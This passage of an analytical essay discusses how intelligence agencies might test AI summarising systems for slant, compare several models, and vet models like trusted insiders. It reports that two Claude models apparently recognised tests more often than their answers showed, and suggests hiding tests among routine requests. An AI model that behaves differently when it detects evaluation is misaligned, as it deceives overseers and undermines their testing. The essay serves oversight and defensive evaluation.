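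To find a fixed slant, the official has to compare the briefing with the whole pile of reports. A random choice of six would include all four reports of an attack only 3% of the time, so a system that includes them in every run is not choosing at random. It might still be choosing those four because they came from the best sources. To check, the official could write a second set in which each report keeps its source but points the other way. A system with a fixed slant would still favour reports of an attack, whereas an even-handed one should now favour reports that point away from it.

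This mirrored test works only if the slant shows up in the invented reports. A slant that affected a single country would not appear in a test about another country, and might not appear in one about a country with a made-up name. Testers can cover the subjects that matter most, but not every subject.

If a system fails the two-run test, the simplest remedy is to leave the leader's opinion out of the request. Similarly, researchers at the AI Security Institute found that AI responses to questions were less sycophantic than responses to statements.

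### Several models, or one model everywhere

Another check is to give the reports to a second model from a different developer. In the earlier example of a million intercepted messages, a sorting system passed on 190 of the 200 that mattered and rejected ten. A second system that also caught 95% of important messages, and made its mistakes independently of the first, would probably find nine or all ten of the rejected messages. If it had the same weakness as the first, such as trouble with one dialect, it might find none.

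The second system would also create more work for analysts. If it too selected 10,000 messages, they might have to read nearly twice as many. And when two models disagree about a summary, someone should look at the reports, because the disagreement doesn't show which model is right.

Models from different companies may make the same mistakes because their developers train them on much of the same text. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between people who worked separately, but stronger than agreement between two copies of one model.

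If every agency used the same model, they could all repeat the same slant. Suppose three agencies each have an 80% chance of reaching the right answer and make their mistakes independently. All three will be wrong less than 1% of the time. If they all adopt the answer of one model that is right 80% of the time, all three will be wrong 20% of the time. Their joint assessment would also contain no dissent to warn readers when that answer was wrong. Buying one model for everyone is cheaper and makes it easier to share work, but an agency that gives up its own analysis has little to add to a joint assessment.

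### Treating AI as a trusted insider

In June 2026 Graves proposed that agencies watch AI systems the way they watch officers with access to secrets. She thinks existing checks don't quite cover whether an agency can still trust a system with the access it has. Testers check whether the system performs as specified, and cybersecurity staff check whether someone has broken into it.

Her main comparison is with Philby, the Soviet spy inside MI6 who became its chief liaison officer in Washington. A list of the documents he stole would not have shown how he influenced his colleagues' understanding of Moscow. Similarly, an AI system that helps analysts decide which reports matter could do harm without leaking anything.

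Graves would give the job to a counterintelligence officer who works for the agency, not the company that sold the model. The officer would track which data each system had used and which reports it had helped to write, and check whether it behaved differently in routine and important work. The agency would also vet each model repeatedly, as it does its staff, because models change and developers discover new faults. If a model proved unreliable, the agency would review the judgments it had influenced, because the developer can repair the model but can't withdraw an intelligence estimate or tell a president which of his past briefings were wrong.

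Philby is an imperfect comparison for a slanted model, because he was loyal to another country and could change his methods when colleagues grew suspicious, while a model may have picked up its slant by accident. An agency can also copy a model, put it through thousands of tests and, with the right tools, partly read its internal activity, none of which MI6 could do with Philby.

An untrustworthy analyst or model can pass repeated tests. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed his polygraph examinations. Graves reports that an Anthropic tool, which translates a model's internal activity into words, suggested that two Claude models had recognised they were being tested more often than their written answers indicated. Agencies could make their tests harder to recognise by hiding them among ordinary requests.

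Graves imagines officials discovering a distortion after six months, but she doesn't estimate how long it would take to check the reports the model had helped with. At 20 reports each working day, there would be about 2,600. If each took two hours to check, one person would need about two and a half years. The agency could shorten the work by rerunning the reports through another model and starting with those whose conclusions changed, but only if it had kept the original material, the instructions and a record of which version of the model it had used. Keeping all that in one place would create a very attractive target for foreign spies.

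Few people have both a security clearance and the technical knowledge for the job, and developers may be reluctant to let them examine a model's internal workings. Frequent vetting would also slow down updates, which conflicts with Ratcliffe's wish to buy technology faster. Graves expects most anomalies to have innocent explanations, so the officers would spend much of their time on false alarms.

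I think the cost is justified for systems that choose or summarise what leaders read, but probably not for a tool that corrects an analyst's grammar. Most of the money should go to vetting before deployment, because a review of past judgments may come too late. In August 1964, for example, American bombers took off about eight hours after the NSA issued its faulty translation.
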